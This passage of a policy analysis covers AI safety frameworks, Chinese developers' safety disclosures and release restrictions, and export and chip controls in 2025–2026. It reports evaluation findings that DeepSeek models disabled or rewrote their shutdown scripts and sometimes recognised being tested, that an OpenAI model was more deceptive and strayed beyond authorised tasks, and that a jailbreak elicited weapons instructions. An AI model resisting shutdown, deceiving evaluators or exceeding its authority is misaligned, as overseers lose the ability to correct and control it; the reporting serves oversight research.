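While cheap Chinese models gained users, several safety practices spread or became more demanding. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the American non-profit evaluator METR, lists twelve companies with published frontier safety frameworks. Several of these frameworks, including Meta's, Microsoft's and Amazon's, appeared in early 2025, within weeks of the release of DeepSeek's R1. The companies had promised them at the Seoul summit the previous May, so DeepSeek didn't necessarily prompt them, but the shock of R1 evidently didn't stop the companies from publishing.

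Twenty companies signed the Seoul commitments, but METR lists only 12 frameworks. Mistral signed but is not on the list. The list does include companies from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, so companies outside the United States had also adopted frameworks.

Google DeepMind and Meta strengthened their frameworks in April 2026. Google DeepMind (2025) announced an additional capability level in certain areas in an update to an earlier post. Meta called its new framework significantly more rigorous and applied it to both open and closed models. In the framework, Meta promises a report for every frontier release and an update if it later publishes a closed model's weights. Its 2025 open-weight models had no such reports.

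Two companies also held back products. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. In September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI held the model back even though Z.ai had published GLM-5.3, a strong foreign rival, only weeks earlier.

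These decisions are better evidence than written promises because they could lose the companies sales. Competition may still have had an effect, since both companies might have been more cautious without it. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks, and business customers don't want such a product. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay was probably short. Restricting Mythos Preview is stronger evidence of restraint for the public's benefit, because the model's hacking ability mainly endangered people other than Anthropic's customers.

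Some governments also placed new legal requirements on AI developers, the opposite of what a regulatory race to the bottom predicts. Williams and Freund report that company frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI rules. Anthropic (2026) counts this as a success of its original policy.

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* stopped tracking persuasion because OpenAI thought the risk did not meet its definition of severe harm. European rules seem to have led the company to address the subject again. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU law, includes harmful manipulation, one of the main risks in the EU's code of practice. OpenAI still describes its work on manipulation as exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

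The record of governments is mixed. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, from December 2025, reported that Britain's technology minister, Liz Kendall, had confirmed there would be no AI bill in the next parliamentary session. The delay may reflect worry about foreign rivals, but the government may also have other priorities. In Washington, supporters of a federal measure to override state AI laws had just failed to get it into the annual defence bill. Transformer expected an executive order instead.

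### Separating three possible causes

When a company says it loosened a rule because of "competition", it may mean pressure from cheap foreign models, an American rival or a government that rewards speed. These pressures can be hard to tell apart because all three grew stronger in 2025 and 2026.

| Possible cause | What would point to it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign open-weight models | A company or government names them when it changes a rule, or acts soon after they take its customers | Strong for the American turn towards open models, weak for looser safety frameworks |
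| Competition among American companies | Policies change when another American company gets closer, or the company names American rivals | Fairly strong for Anthropic's withdrawn pledge |
| Domestic politics | Companies drop promises after governments fail to pass matching rules | Anthropic gives this as a reason |

Part of the evidence that American competition influenced Anthropic's decision to drop its safety pledge is that the companies closest to it in capability at the time were American. The Star's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* (2026), a Bloomberg report, names OpenAI, Google and xAI as rivals. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive said that it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". The executive could have had Chinese companies in mind as well.

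Anthropic's own announcement mentions neither China nor open-weight models. It gives three reasons for changing the policy:

- Tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a danger threshold. This made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.
- The political climate had turned against regulation and towards competitiveness and growth.
- The strictest future safeguards would be very hard for one company to achieve alone.

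The first reason would apply even without foreign competition. The second is about domestic politics, but it may indirectly involve China, because "competitiveness" in Washington often means staying ahead of China. R1 could plausibly have made American politicians less willing to regulate, and their reluctance could have influenced Anthropic, but the announcement is not evidence of this.

Williams and Freund add that Anthropic's old policy gave it a reason not to conclude that a model had crossed a threshold, because that conclusion could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Removing this incentive could make risk assessments more honest even if Anthropic had no competitors.

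OpenAI's clause is harder to attribute to competition from DeepSeek. The company published it three months after R1, but the clause refers to any frontier developer, and the framework mentions a growing number of laboratories only in general terms. According to Transformer's December 2025 issue, OpenAI declared an internal "code red" in response to Google's Gemini 3 the same week DeepSeek released V3.2. This suggests that OpenAI saw Google as the more urgent rival, though it doesn't show that OpenAI cut any safety work.

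Ramp's payment data showed no customer losses at OpenAI or Anthropic by July 2026, so a fall in sales probably doesn't explain the changes both companies had already made. Fear of future losses might explain them, and internal documents would be the best evidence of that.

### "If we slow down, China will not"

People often use this sentence to argue against safety rules, but it combines several claims about cause and effect:

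1. Chinese developers would keep their pace if American companies slowed down.
2. They would then catch up or take the lead.
3. The result would be more dangerous than if nobody had slowed down.

The size of the lead matters for the second claim. If Chinese developers are four months behind and keep their pace, they would still be two months behind after a two-month pause by American companies, but eight months ahead after a one-year pause. The argument is therefore much stronger against long pauses than against a few extra weeks of testing.

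Even the one-year result assumes that Chinese developers could progress as quickly without new American models to learn from. Some of their progress may depend on distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. They also learn from published American research. If they rely on American work in these ways, slowing American developers would slow them too. Estimating by how much would require knowing how heavily each Chinese developer depends on that work.

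Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators. If Anthropic alone paused development, OpenAI or Google would probably pass it before a Chinese developer did. A rule that applied to every American developer would prevent American rivals from gaining that advantage, whatever China did.

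The restriction of Mythos Preview is a partial test of what would happen if American developers held back. Z.ai still published GLM-5.3 in August, which supports the claim that at least one Chinese developer would carry on. But CAISI estimated that the United States was still about four months ahead, so it kept its lead despite restricting a release. The case is weaker evidence about a slowdown in development, because a company that restricts access to one model can still train the next.

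At least one Chinese developer, Moonshot, has accepted some limits by filtering its training data. It did so after American companies had shown restraint, but there is no good evidence that their example caused the decision.

DeepSeek's V3.2 illustrates why the third claim needs its own evidence, since a rival's carelessness can support very different responses. Transformer found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the model's documentation, and argued that this strengthened the case for American companies to race and cut corners. If dangerous models are going to exist anyway, one more may seem to make little difference. But Transformer also thought V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, and concluded that the missing tests also strengthened the case for restricting chip exports to China and made international agreements more urgent.

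It would be easier to judge the argument if companies and governments recorded the reasons for their decisions. Several findings would support it:

- A company shortens its safety tests after a Chinese release, but not after equally strong American ones.
- Chinese developers keep narrowing the gap during an American slowdown, without relying on new American models.
- OpenAI uses its competitor clause and names a Chinese model as the reason.

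The argument would be weaker if Chinese developers also slowed down or adopted similar limits when American companies did, especially if they said this was a response. It would also be weaker if American companies repeatedly held back and kept their lead. A law requiring all American developers to spend longer on testing would help identify the cause. If the companies had mainly feared one another, they should be willing to accept it. If they opposed it because Chinese developers would be exempt, foreign competition would be a more convincing explanation, though companies may also cite China simply because they dislike regulation.

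## What Chinese developers disclose and how their release practice changed

Several Chinese developers restricted their releases in the second half of 2026. Before that, most had published very little about how they tested their models or what the results were.

### How many releases come with safety results

In October 2026, SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed safety disclosures for 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. The Indian Express reports that 31 of the models (3.6%) had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to that model, and only nine (1.1%) had one by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The remaining 13 presumably came with some information that did not meet SemiAnalysis's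 definition.

To meet that definition, a company had to publish a number or substantive finding about a named model, on a subject such as harmful output, jailbreak resistance, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. General statements about safety training or testing did not count. According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), DeepSeek says in a public document that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks, but the document gives no results for any particular release.

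The 3.6% figure probably overstates how secretive the companies are. SemiAnalysis did not apply a flagship model's result to its other sizes and versions, so a company that tested its flagship thoroughly and released it with nine smaller variants would score only 10%. The count also includes 116 research models and starts three years before the Seoul commitments. Companies also name and number their versions differently, and SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank them by safety.

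There is also no American figure to compare it with. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models, but American companies also release many minor versions, so the same method might give them a low percentage.

SemiAnalysis also found that, as of mid-September, no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. This finding is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on the number of minor variants. A full report on one leading model would have disproved it.

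When a company publishes no safety results, outsiders can't tell whether it ran no tests or kept the results private. Transformer found no sign of pre-release safety tests when DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025. But SCMP's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* had reported earlier that year, citing a person familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek evaluated its models for frontier risks and did not publish the findings. If it did the same with V3.2, it followed the norm of testing before release but not the norm of publishing the results.

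### How Chinese companies compare with others

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit whose president has criticised AI companies for lobbying against binding safety standards, has a panel of experts grade companies from several countries. Three companies failed in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026): DeepSeek, the American company xAI and France's Mistral, which came last. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, and Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. The institute concluded that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one".

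Mistral, a French company subject to strict regulation, received a low grade even though it had signed the Seoul commitments. This suggests that a company's nationality is a poor guide to its safety practice. But some of the grades depend on what a company publishes, so a company that tests privately will score badly on them.

The previous edition, from December 2025, contains stronger evidence against Z.ai. Asia Financial reported that DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had no public safety framework. Z.ai had promised in the Seoul commitments to publish one by February 2025, while DeepSeek and Alibaba had made no such promise. Z.ai therefore defected from a norm it had accepted. METR's December 2025 list of published frameworks also included none from the three Chinese signatories, although two of them, MiniMax and 01.ai, had joined only that year. Mistral, a French company, missed the same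 deadline as Z.ai, so the problem was not limited to China.

The index's reviewers also praised China's binding rules on labelling AI-made content and reporting incidents, which they thought made Chinese companies more accountable than Western ones on some measures. The Seoul signatories treated incident reporting more weakly than any other expectation, so Chinese law went further than the international text on this point.

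### Tests by Chinese institutes

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, started a series of AI safety tests in 2024. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of political scientist Jeff Ding's ChinAI newsletter, describes CAICT's July 2025 results on safety and security in coding. The results covered 15 models, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. CAICT put one model in its safest category and rated three as low risk, nine as medium risk and two as high risk.

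CAICT anonymised most of its results, so they are of little help to a company choosing among the 15 models. In another test, an unnamed Chinese reasoning model produced harmful content three times as often when testers tried to lure it into doing so. CAICT did name DeepSeek's R1 in a joint test with the company Ant Group. That test found that 6% of the model's reasoning touched on sensitive categories. CAICT called this a new type of "content security risk", a term closer to the Chinese state's concern with what people may say than to the dangers discussed at Bletchley.

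For the 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July and promised to issue certificates and publish results. A company with a weak model can presumably choose not to register.

China's official counterpart to UK AISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association, does not fill this gap. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that the association, founded in February 2025, mainly represents China abroad and does not test models itself. Some of its members, including CAICT, do test models, but Singer and colleagues add that the quality of those tests is sometimes unclear.

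Two Chinese groups published much more specific results in autumn 2026. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group with members from Tsinghua University, put DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash through 34 evaluations in October. The model disabled software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests when it received only a warning of the shutdown, and in 2% when the testers told it to allow the shutdown. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model did better than earlier V4 models in several other tests. Fangcun took no money from DeepSeek and used the same service as any customer. It cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in normal use.

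DeepSeek paid for the second evaluation, in which Concordia AI assessed V4 Pro 0813, the version of DeepSeek's flagship model released on 13 August. Concordia AI says in its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) that it designed and ran the tests itself, that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and that the fee did not depend on them. The evaluation covered cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control (Faisal, *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, 2026).

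V4 Pro rewrote the script meant to shut it down in 40% of the relevant tests when run without the filters that DeepSeek adds on its own servers, and in 12% with them. Downloaded copies don't include these filters. The tests used scripted scenarios, and Concordia AI urged caution about what they imply for real use.

DeepSeek allowed an embarrassing result to appear, which is good evidence that the assessment was independent. But Concordia AI published the assessment on 25 November, more than three months after the release and too late to affect the decision to publish the weights.

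### What changed between August and November

Z.ai was the first to delay a release. On 14 August 2026 it announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments in the meantime. Z.ai also said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, and offered to scan open-source projects for free.

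This was a staged release like Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview, but it lasted only two weeks, whereas Anthropic was still keeping Mythos Preview out of general release in November. Two weeks may give a few partners time to fix flaws that the model has already found, but most organisations need longer to install the fixes. Z.ai had also deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, so it had helped to create the risk that it was delaying.

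A month later, on 14 September, a national standards committee supervised by China's internet regulator published the third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the 2025 version had already discussed the spread of open models and their possible use in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Version 3.0 adds the risk of models that acquire permissions or resources without authorisation, evade safety controls, deceive evaluators and hide their capabilities. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, describes this as the first official Chinese warning that the most powerful models might resist being shut down.

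The framework brings China's official list of dangers much closer to those that worry American and British researchers, but it does not require companies to address them. SemiAnalysis found that the framework imposes no mandatory duties linked to a model's capability, and that China's binding rules mostly concern applications and their effects on users.

In November, Tencent and Moonshot released models with reduced offensive cyber abilities. That month, Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg that Tencent had cut such functions from its Hy4 model before release. Moonshot's model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model with filtered training data.

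Alibaba also reduced its newest flagship's offensive abilities and withheld the weights. The company has not moved steadily towards closed models. Earlier in 2026 it offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own service, then resumed publishing the weights of its top models with Qwen 3.8. On 4 December, a few weeks after withholding the new flagship's weights, Alibaba released those of a much smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B.

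### DeepSeek's policy of 3 December

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk on 3 December. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Under the policy, DeepSeek will decide separately whether to offer a model on its own servers and whether to publish the weights. Exame (2026) notes that the company restated its commitment to open weights and announced no plan to close any particular model.

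How strict DeepSeek will be depends on how a new model compares with existing ones. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) gives the fullest account in English of the three levels:

| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased release, and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
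| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Committee approval, and a red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin |

DeepSeek assigns a level in each of the four areas, because a model with ordinary results overall may still be unusually good at hacking. The company will assess what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well the safeguards work, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). A model's tendencies matter for risks such as deception, since it may be able to deceive people but show little tendency to do it.

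In its red-line analysis, DeepSeek compares the risk that remains after its precautions with a red line, a level of risk it considers unacceptable. The safety margin is the distance between the two. If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability. The red-line categories come from a risk framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute.

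DeepSeek has set no numerical limits. It says in its policy that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is still developing. Two competent experts could therefore disagree about whether the same test results leave a large enough margin. DeepSeek must record its reasoning for L3 models internally but has not promised to publish it.

*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that DeepSeek must also test every model it plans to publish without the filters on its servers. The rule is sensible, given the gap between 12% and 40% in Concordia AI's shutdown tests. But an attacker who has the weights can also fine-tune away the model's refusals, and the published descriptions of the policy mention only the removal of server filters. OpenAI went further before it released gpt-oss by fine-tuning a copy to perform malicious tasks.

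Because the levels are relative, a model's level can fall without the model becoming safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the strongest open-weight model scores 50 on a cyber test and the best closed model scores 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 60 is at L2 and needs a red-line analysis. If Alibaba publishes the weights of a model that scores 65 before DeepSeek releases its model, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs the analysis.

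The levels therefore have the same weakness as marginal risk, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Only the red-line analysis at L2 could stop a series of slightly stronger models, and it works only if someone is willing to refuse a release.

Closed developers also affect the levels in DeepSeek's policy. ChinaTechNews says the closed models used for comparison are those available through an API. If that excludes models with restricted access, such as Mythos Preview, L3 starts at a lower level of ability, so DeepSeek's policy becomes stricter when American developers restrict access to their models.

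For now, L3 will probably apply to few of DeepSeek's models, so the L2 rules are likely to matter more. V4-Pro trailed the best closed models by months in the British and American tests, so it would not have reached L3 for cyberattacks.

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts. DeepSeek has promised to keep the staff who evaluate models independent of those who manage releases, but people with an interest in releasing a model will evidently sit on the committee that approves it.

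Customers should at least learn more than before. 程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that DeepSeek will publish a model card, a document describing the model, with each general-purpose release. ChinaTechNews adds that the card must confirm which risks the company evaluated and explain why it decided to publish. Under SemiAnalysis's definition, a release like V3.2 would now count as a disclosure if the card also includes actual results, but not if it merely states that DeepSeek did the evaluations.

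### Why the companies changed course

Fear of real harm is a believable motive, especially for the cuts in cyber ability. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models would soon reach a point "where it's actually possible to do harm", shortly after CrowdStrike published its findings on Vapor Panda's use of DeepSeek. Moonshot's conduct fits this motive well, because it made its model worse at one dangerous task and still gave the weights away, which gained it no captive customers. However, a company that cared only about bad publicity might have done the same.

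State pressure also grew during these months. Cheung and Wang report that commerce ministry officials, at their meetings with Z.ai and other developers, raised the idea of treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offence. In October, the ministry drafted an export ban on AI tools for attacking critical systems. In early November, China's main economic planning body said it was speeding up new safety standards for developers.

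Legal scholars had already proposed limits on open releases. At a roundtable organised by China's supreme court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed that developers register basic open models with the authorities, submit frontier ones to export controls and security assessments, and in principle keep the most sensitive ones closed. Huang Li proposed banning the release of weights that could reveal how to make the components of biological or chemical weapons. DeepSeek's three levels resemble Chen's, but DeepSeek, not the state, decides which level applies.

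The order of events suggests that the government had some influence, but it doesn't show how much. Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 came a month before the new safety framework and two months before the draft export ban. Moonshot had to choose what to remove from its training data before it trained K3.1 Pro, so some of that work may also have started before the draft. Officials may have said privately what they wanted, as they did with Z.ai in the summer.

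The state's reasons may also differ from those of safety researchers abroad. Charles Li, chief analyst at TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees advanced cyber capabilities as strategic assets. A government with that view would want to keep the best hacking models from foreigners but might be willing to use them itself.

### Xi's speech and what Beijing wants

Outsiders have disagreed about what China's leaders want from open models. In July, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness", and some observers concluded that China had chosen open weights regardless of the risk.

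Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that others have read too much into Xi's phrase about open source. The phrase comes from a 2017 plan, written before anyone was publishing large language models. Xi offered four views on AI development, and the second was to increase awareness of risk and keep AI secure and controllable. Near the end, he also called for better measures against loss of control. Chinese law on generative AI similarly gives development and security equal weight. In Webster's reading, the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

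Webster infers that Chinese officials did not consider models such as Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk, because the government could have stopped their release. One possible reason, which an engineer at Z.ai gave Cheung and Wang, is that few people have the computing power to run such large models at a scale that would threaten China, and that the United States already has better ones. Webster adds that China can wait, because American developers are about six months ahead and will probably meet new dangers first.

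Webster thinks a serious cyber incident or a demonstration that a model can help create a dangerous pathogen could change the government's mind. Even then, officials might require filtered training data or stronger refusals and let developers keep publishing weights. He considers a threat to Communist Party rule a less likely trigger, because the state already monitors Chinese online platforms closely.

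The events after August fit this reading fairly well. *China's Mythos Moment*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, had described three possible futures for a Chinese model as capable as Mythos Preview: a release with little interference, access for ministries and trusted companies first, or complete secrecy. It called the second "Glasswing with Chinese Characteristics", after the programme through which Anthropic shared Mythos Preview. Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 was somewhere between the first two, since it gave selected partners the model two weeks before releasing it to everyone.

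### European law, business and American examples

DeepSeek may also have had European law in mind. It uses the term "systemic risk", the EU's term for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models. Its four areas are nearly the same as those in the sample safety framework that METR drew mainly from a draft of the EU's code of practice: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The match on harmful manipulation is the most suggestive, since OpenAI seems to have returned to that subject because of European rules.

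The resemblance shows that DeepSeek's staff probably knew the European categories, but it is weak evidence that they were trying to comply. They could have taken the categories from Chinese researchers, who follow the same international debate. News accounts of the policy mention no commitment to the EU code. ChinaTechNews warns that organisations subject to the EU's AI Act may still have to run their own tests on the downloaded weights.

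Business reasons explain Alibaba's conduct better than they explain DeepSeek's. Alibaba runs a large cloud service, and a customer who can't download the best Qwen model has to rent it there. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports of a January 2026 dispute inside the company between engineers who wanted to publish all the weights and managers who cared more about income from the hosted service. Webster thinks business was the most likely reason for the closed version of Qwen 3.6. When Alibaba went back to publishing its top models, it asked other companies that hosted them for a share of their revenue.

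DeepSeek could profit in a similar way. Inc. Russia points out that business customers would depend more on DeepSeek's own service if the company stopped publishing its strongest models. But those customers could switch to open models from Moonshot or Alibaba, and Chinese start-ups lack the chips to serve all their users while training new models. Giving the weights to other hosts eases that shortage because those hosts can serve some of the users.

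Under its policy, DeepSeek would withhold only models that are unusually capable in one of four dangerous areas, whereas a company with purely commercial motives would withhold its best model regardless of what it was good at. If DeepSeek later withheld a model without naming the area or the risk, it would be much more plausible that its reasons were commercial.

Chinese developers also had American examples to follow. Z.ai's partner programme in August resembled Anthropic's in April, and DeepSeek's levels, capability tests and internal committee resemble arrangements at American companies. 刘 notes that OpenAI reported in November that it had paused some internal training to meet safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January. According to 程, both companies announced further measures to slow down two days before DeepSeek published its policy.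 DeepSeek could hardly have written the policy and set up a committee in two days, so any influence probably came from earlier American practice.

DeepSeek adapted a kind of document that American companies had developed, adding red lines from a Chinese framework and rules for open weights that most American companies don't need. Acharya's theory of localisation would predict this. The rules still include tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, so they keep the central part of the original norm. Singer and colleagues saw the same pattern in the creation of China's safety association, where ideas from abroad changed to suit Chinese politics.

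### Promises and outside checks

Nobody yet knows whether DeepSeek will follow its policy. 刘 doubts that companies will strictly enforce their own safety rules when those rules conflict with their commercial interests. Chinese law does little to remove that doubt. According to ChinAI, Zhang Linghan, who directs an institute of AI law in Beijing, has said that China's frontier regulation doesn't require regular adversarial testing and depends mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government.

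Earlier experience with China's rules gives some reason for scepticism. In late 2025, staff of the China Media Project used a simple jailbreak on DeepSeek's R1 and a large Qwen model and obtained instructions for making drugs, poisons and explosives. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reports that the same jailbreak had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier and that OpenAI had since blocked it. DeepSeek had published a jailbreak rate up to three times that of comparable models, and said that an added control system dealt with the problem. But the testers got the instructions through DeepSeek's website, where that system should have been running.

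That case shows that a company can disclose a weakness, announce a remedy and leave users no better protected. But the case is a year old, and newer DeepSeek models have done better. Fangcun found stronger safety controls in V4.1 Flash than in earlier V4 versions, before DeepSeek had announced any policy on systemic risk.

Outside groups can check some of DeepSeek's new promises without its help. They can see whether each release comes with a model card that states the risks and the reasons for publishing. They can also download the weights and repeat the tests without filters, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. But they can't see the safety margin in an internal file or how the committee voted. They also might not hear about a model DeepSeek decided to withhold, even though such a decision would be the best evidence that the policy had changed what the company does.

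## Instruments that act on developers and their governments

DeepSeek wrote its own release policy and can rewrite it at any time. Governments can put pressure on a developer by controlling its exports, cutting off its supply of chips, setting conditions for access to their markets, or agreeing on limits with its home government. Developers and standards bodies can also write common rules for releases. All of these measures have to take effect before a model's weights are published, because no government can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

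### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI. The draft would ban exports of six of these and require a licence for the other 17, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

China's planned export bans cover AI tools that write malicious code and keep changing it to avoid detection, if the tools can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They also cover models trained on "core data", which China considers especially sensitive. Tools that find software flaws would need a licence once they met certain benchmarks (Akin, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions*, 2026).

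For large general models, a developer would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture if the model met any one of three tests. ChinaTalk (2026) compared the tests with existing models:

| Test | Chinese models that met it on 20 October 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training took at least 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications) | None. The largest had used about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold | It has no effect until Chinese developers have much more computing power |
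| At least 2 trillion parameters | Four, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max, but none from DeepSeek or Z.ai | A developer can design a model slightly below the limit |
| Among the world's top ten on some measure of performance | Depends on the ranking | The draft names no ranking body, and rankings often disagree |

The size tests are a poor guide to danger. GLM-5.3 was much better than Kimi K3 at writing attack code, but it falls below both size limits, while Kimi K3 is above the parameter limit. The ranking test could cover GLM-5.3 because it includes specialised abilities. But it also includes worldwide usage and safety performance, so a model might need a licence because it is cheap and popular, or because it ranks among the ten safest.

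What the developer does with a restricted model also matters:

| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use the model through an app, website or programming interface | No control |
| Installs the model on servers abroad | Counts as an export and needs a licence |
| Installs it on servers abroad that the developer itself owns | Counts as an export, but may qualify for an automatic licence |
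| Publishes the weights | May qualify for an automatic licence, and the controls no longer apply once the technology is public |

An automatic licence would let an export go ahead once the developer had registered it, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Officials would learn of a release in advance and could put pressure on the developer. But the licence tests concern a model's size, rank, training data and use, so a developer could go through the licensing system without checking whether its model helps with biological weapons.

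It is also unclear how the ban on attack tools would apply to a general model that happens to be good at hacking. Automatic licences are available only for restricted technologies, not banned ones. However, Akin reports that the exemption for public technology covers every AI item on the list, including the banned ones. The exemption could therefore speed up some of the dangerous releases the control is meant to slow because, as ChinaTalk points out, it gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

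The catalogue was still a draft on 20 November, five days after the comment period ended. But the duty to register exports took effect on 16 October, and it also applies to exports that were already under way on that date. It covers selling the technology, licensing it abroad and passing control of it to a foreign owner. It is unsettled whether the duty also covers publishing weights. ChinaTalk noticed that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases.

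The draft has probably had some effect already. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson link it to the reduced hacking abilities of new models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot. But as the earlier timeline showed, the companies may have started some of these reductions before the ministries published anything.

Encryption controls failed partly because they didn't cover foreign suppliers. Here the main suppliers' own government would apply the control, which makes it unusually powerful, but other governments can't direct it. China's commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse by "non-state actors or malicious entities" and keep AI under human control. ChinaTalk thinks the rules on the largest models look more like protection of intellectual property, and the rules on cyber tools more like state security. If Beijing later decided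 that market share mattered more, it could approve every licence, and foreign governments that had relied on the controls would have no way to object.

Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, written after the commerce ministry met developers in the summer, suggests watching for two signs: a developer that stops publishing its best model, and an open-weight model with limits that the government required. Alibaba's decision to withhold its flagship model in November fits the first sign, but the company also had commercial reasons to withhold it.

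### The American rule on rented chips

The United States has tried to limit what Chinese developers can build by denying them advanced chips. For years, the developers could get around this by renting American chips in other countries. A rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in force since 19 November 2026, is meant to prevent this. BIS (2026) says it brings the rules on remote access closer to those on physical shipments.

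A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The threshold for this computing power is equal to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and applies to one data centre or to several that work together as one. Data centres that already exceed it for such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission.

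If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for a long training run, 750 chips perform 3 × 10^17 a second. At that rate, they would need roughly two years for the 2 × 10^25 operations used to train the largest Chinese models. A developer that stayed below the threshold could still fine-tune existing models, which takes far less computing power, but it could not train a flagship model fast enough to compete.

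The rule depends on data centres knowing who their customers are. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chip exporters must keep records of customer checks, including checks on indirect ownership, and treat missing information as a warning sign. A Chinese developer could try to hide behind an intermediary. The Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that investigators already suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that serves Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

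The rule may also be open to a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise companies that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over such services, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation.

In the same document, BIS formally removed a US export control on the unpublished weights of advanced AI models, which the Biden administration had introduced in January 2025 and nobody had ever enforced, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports. That control used the same threshold of 10^26 operations as China's draft control on exporting weights. The US removal and the Chinese proposal came within five weeks of each other.

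### Distillation and the delayed flagships

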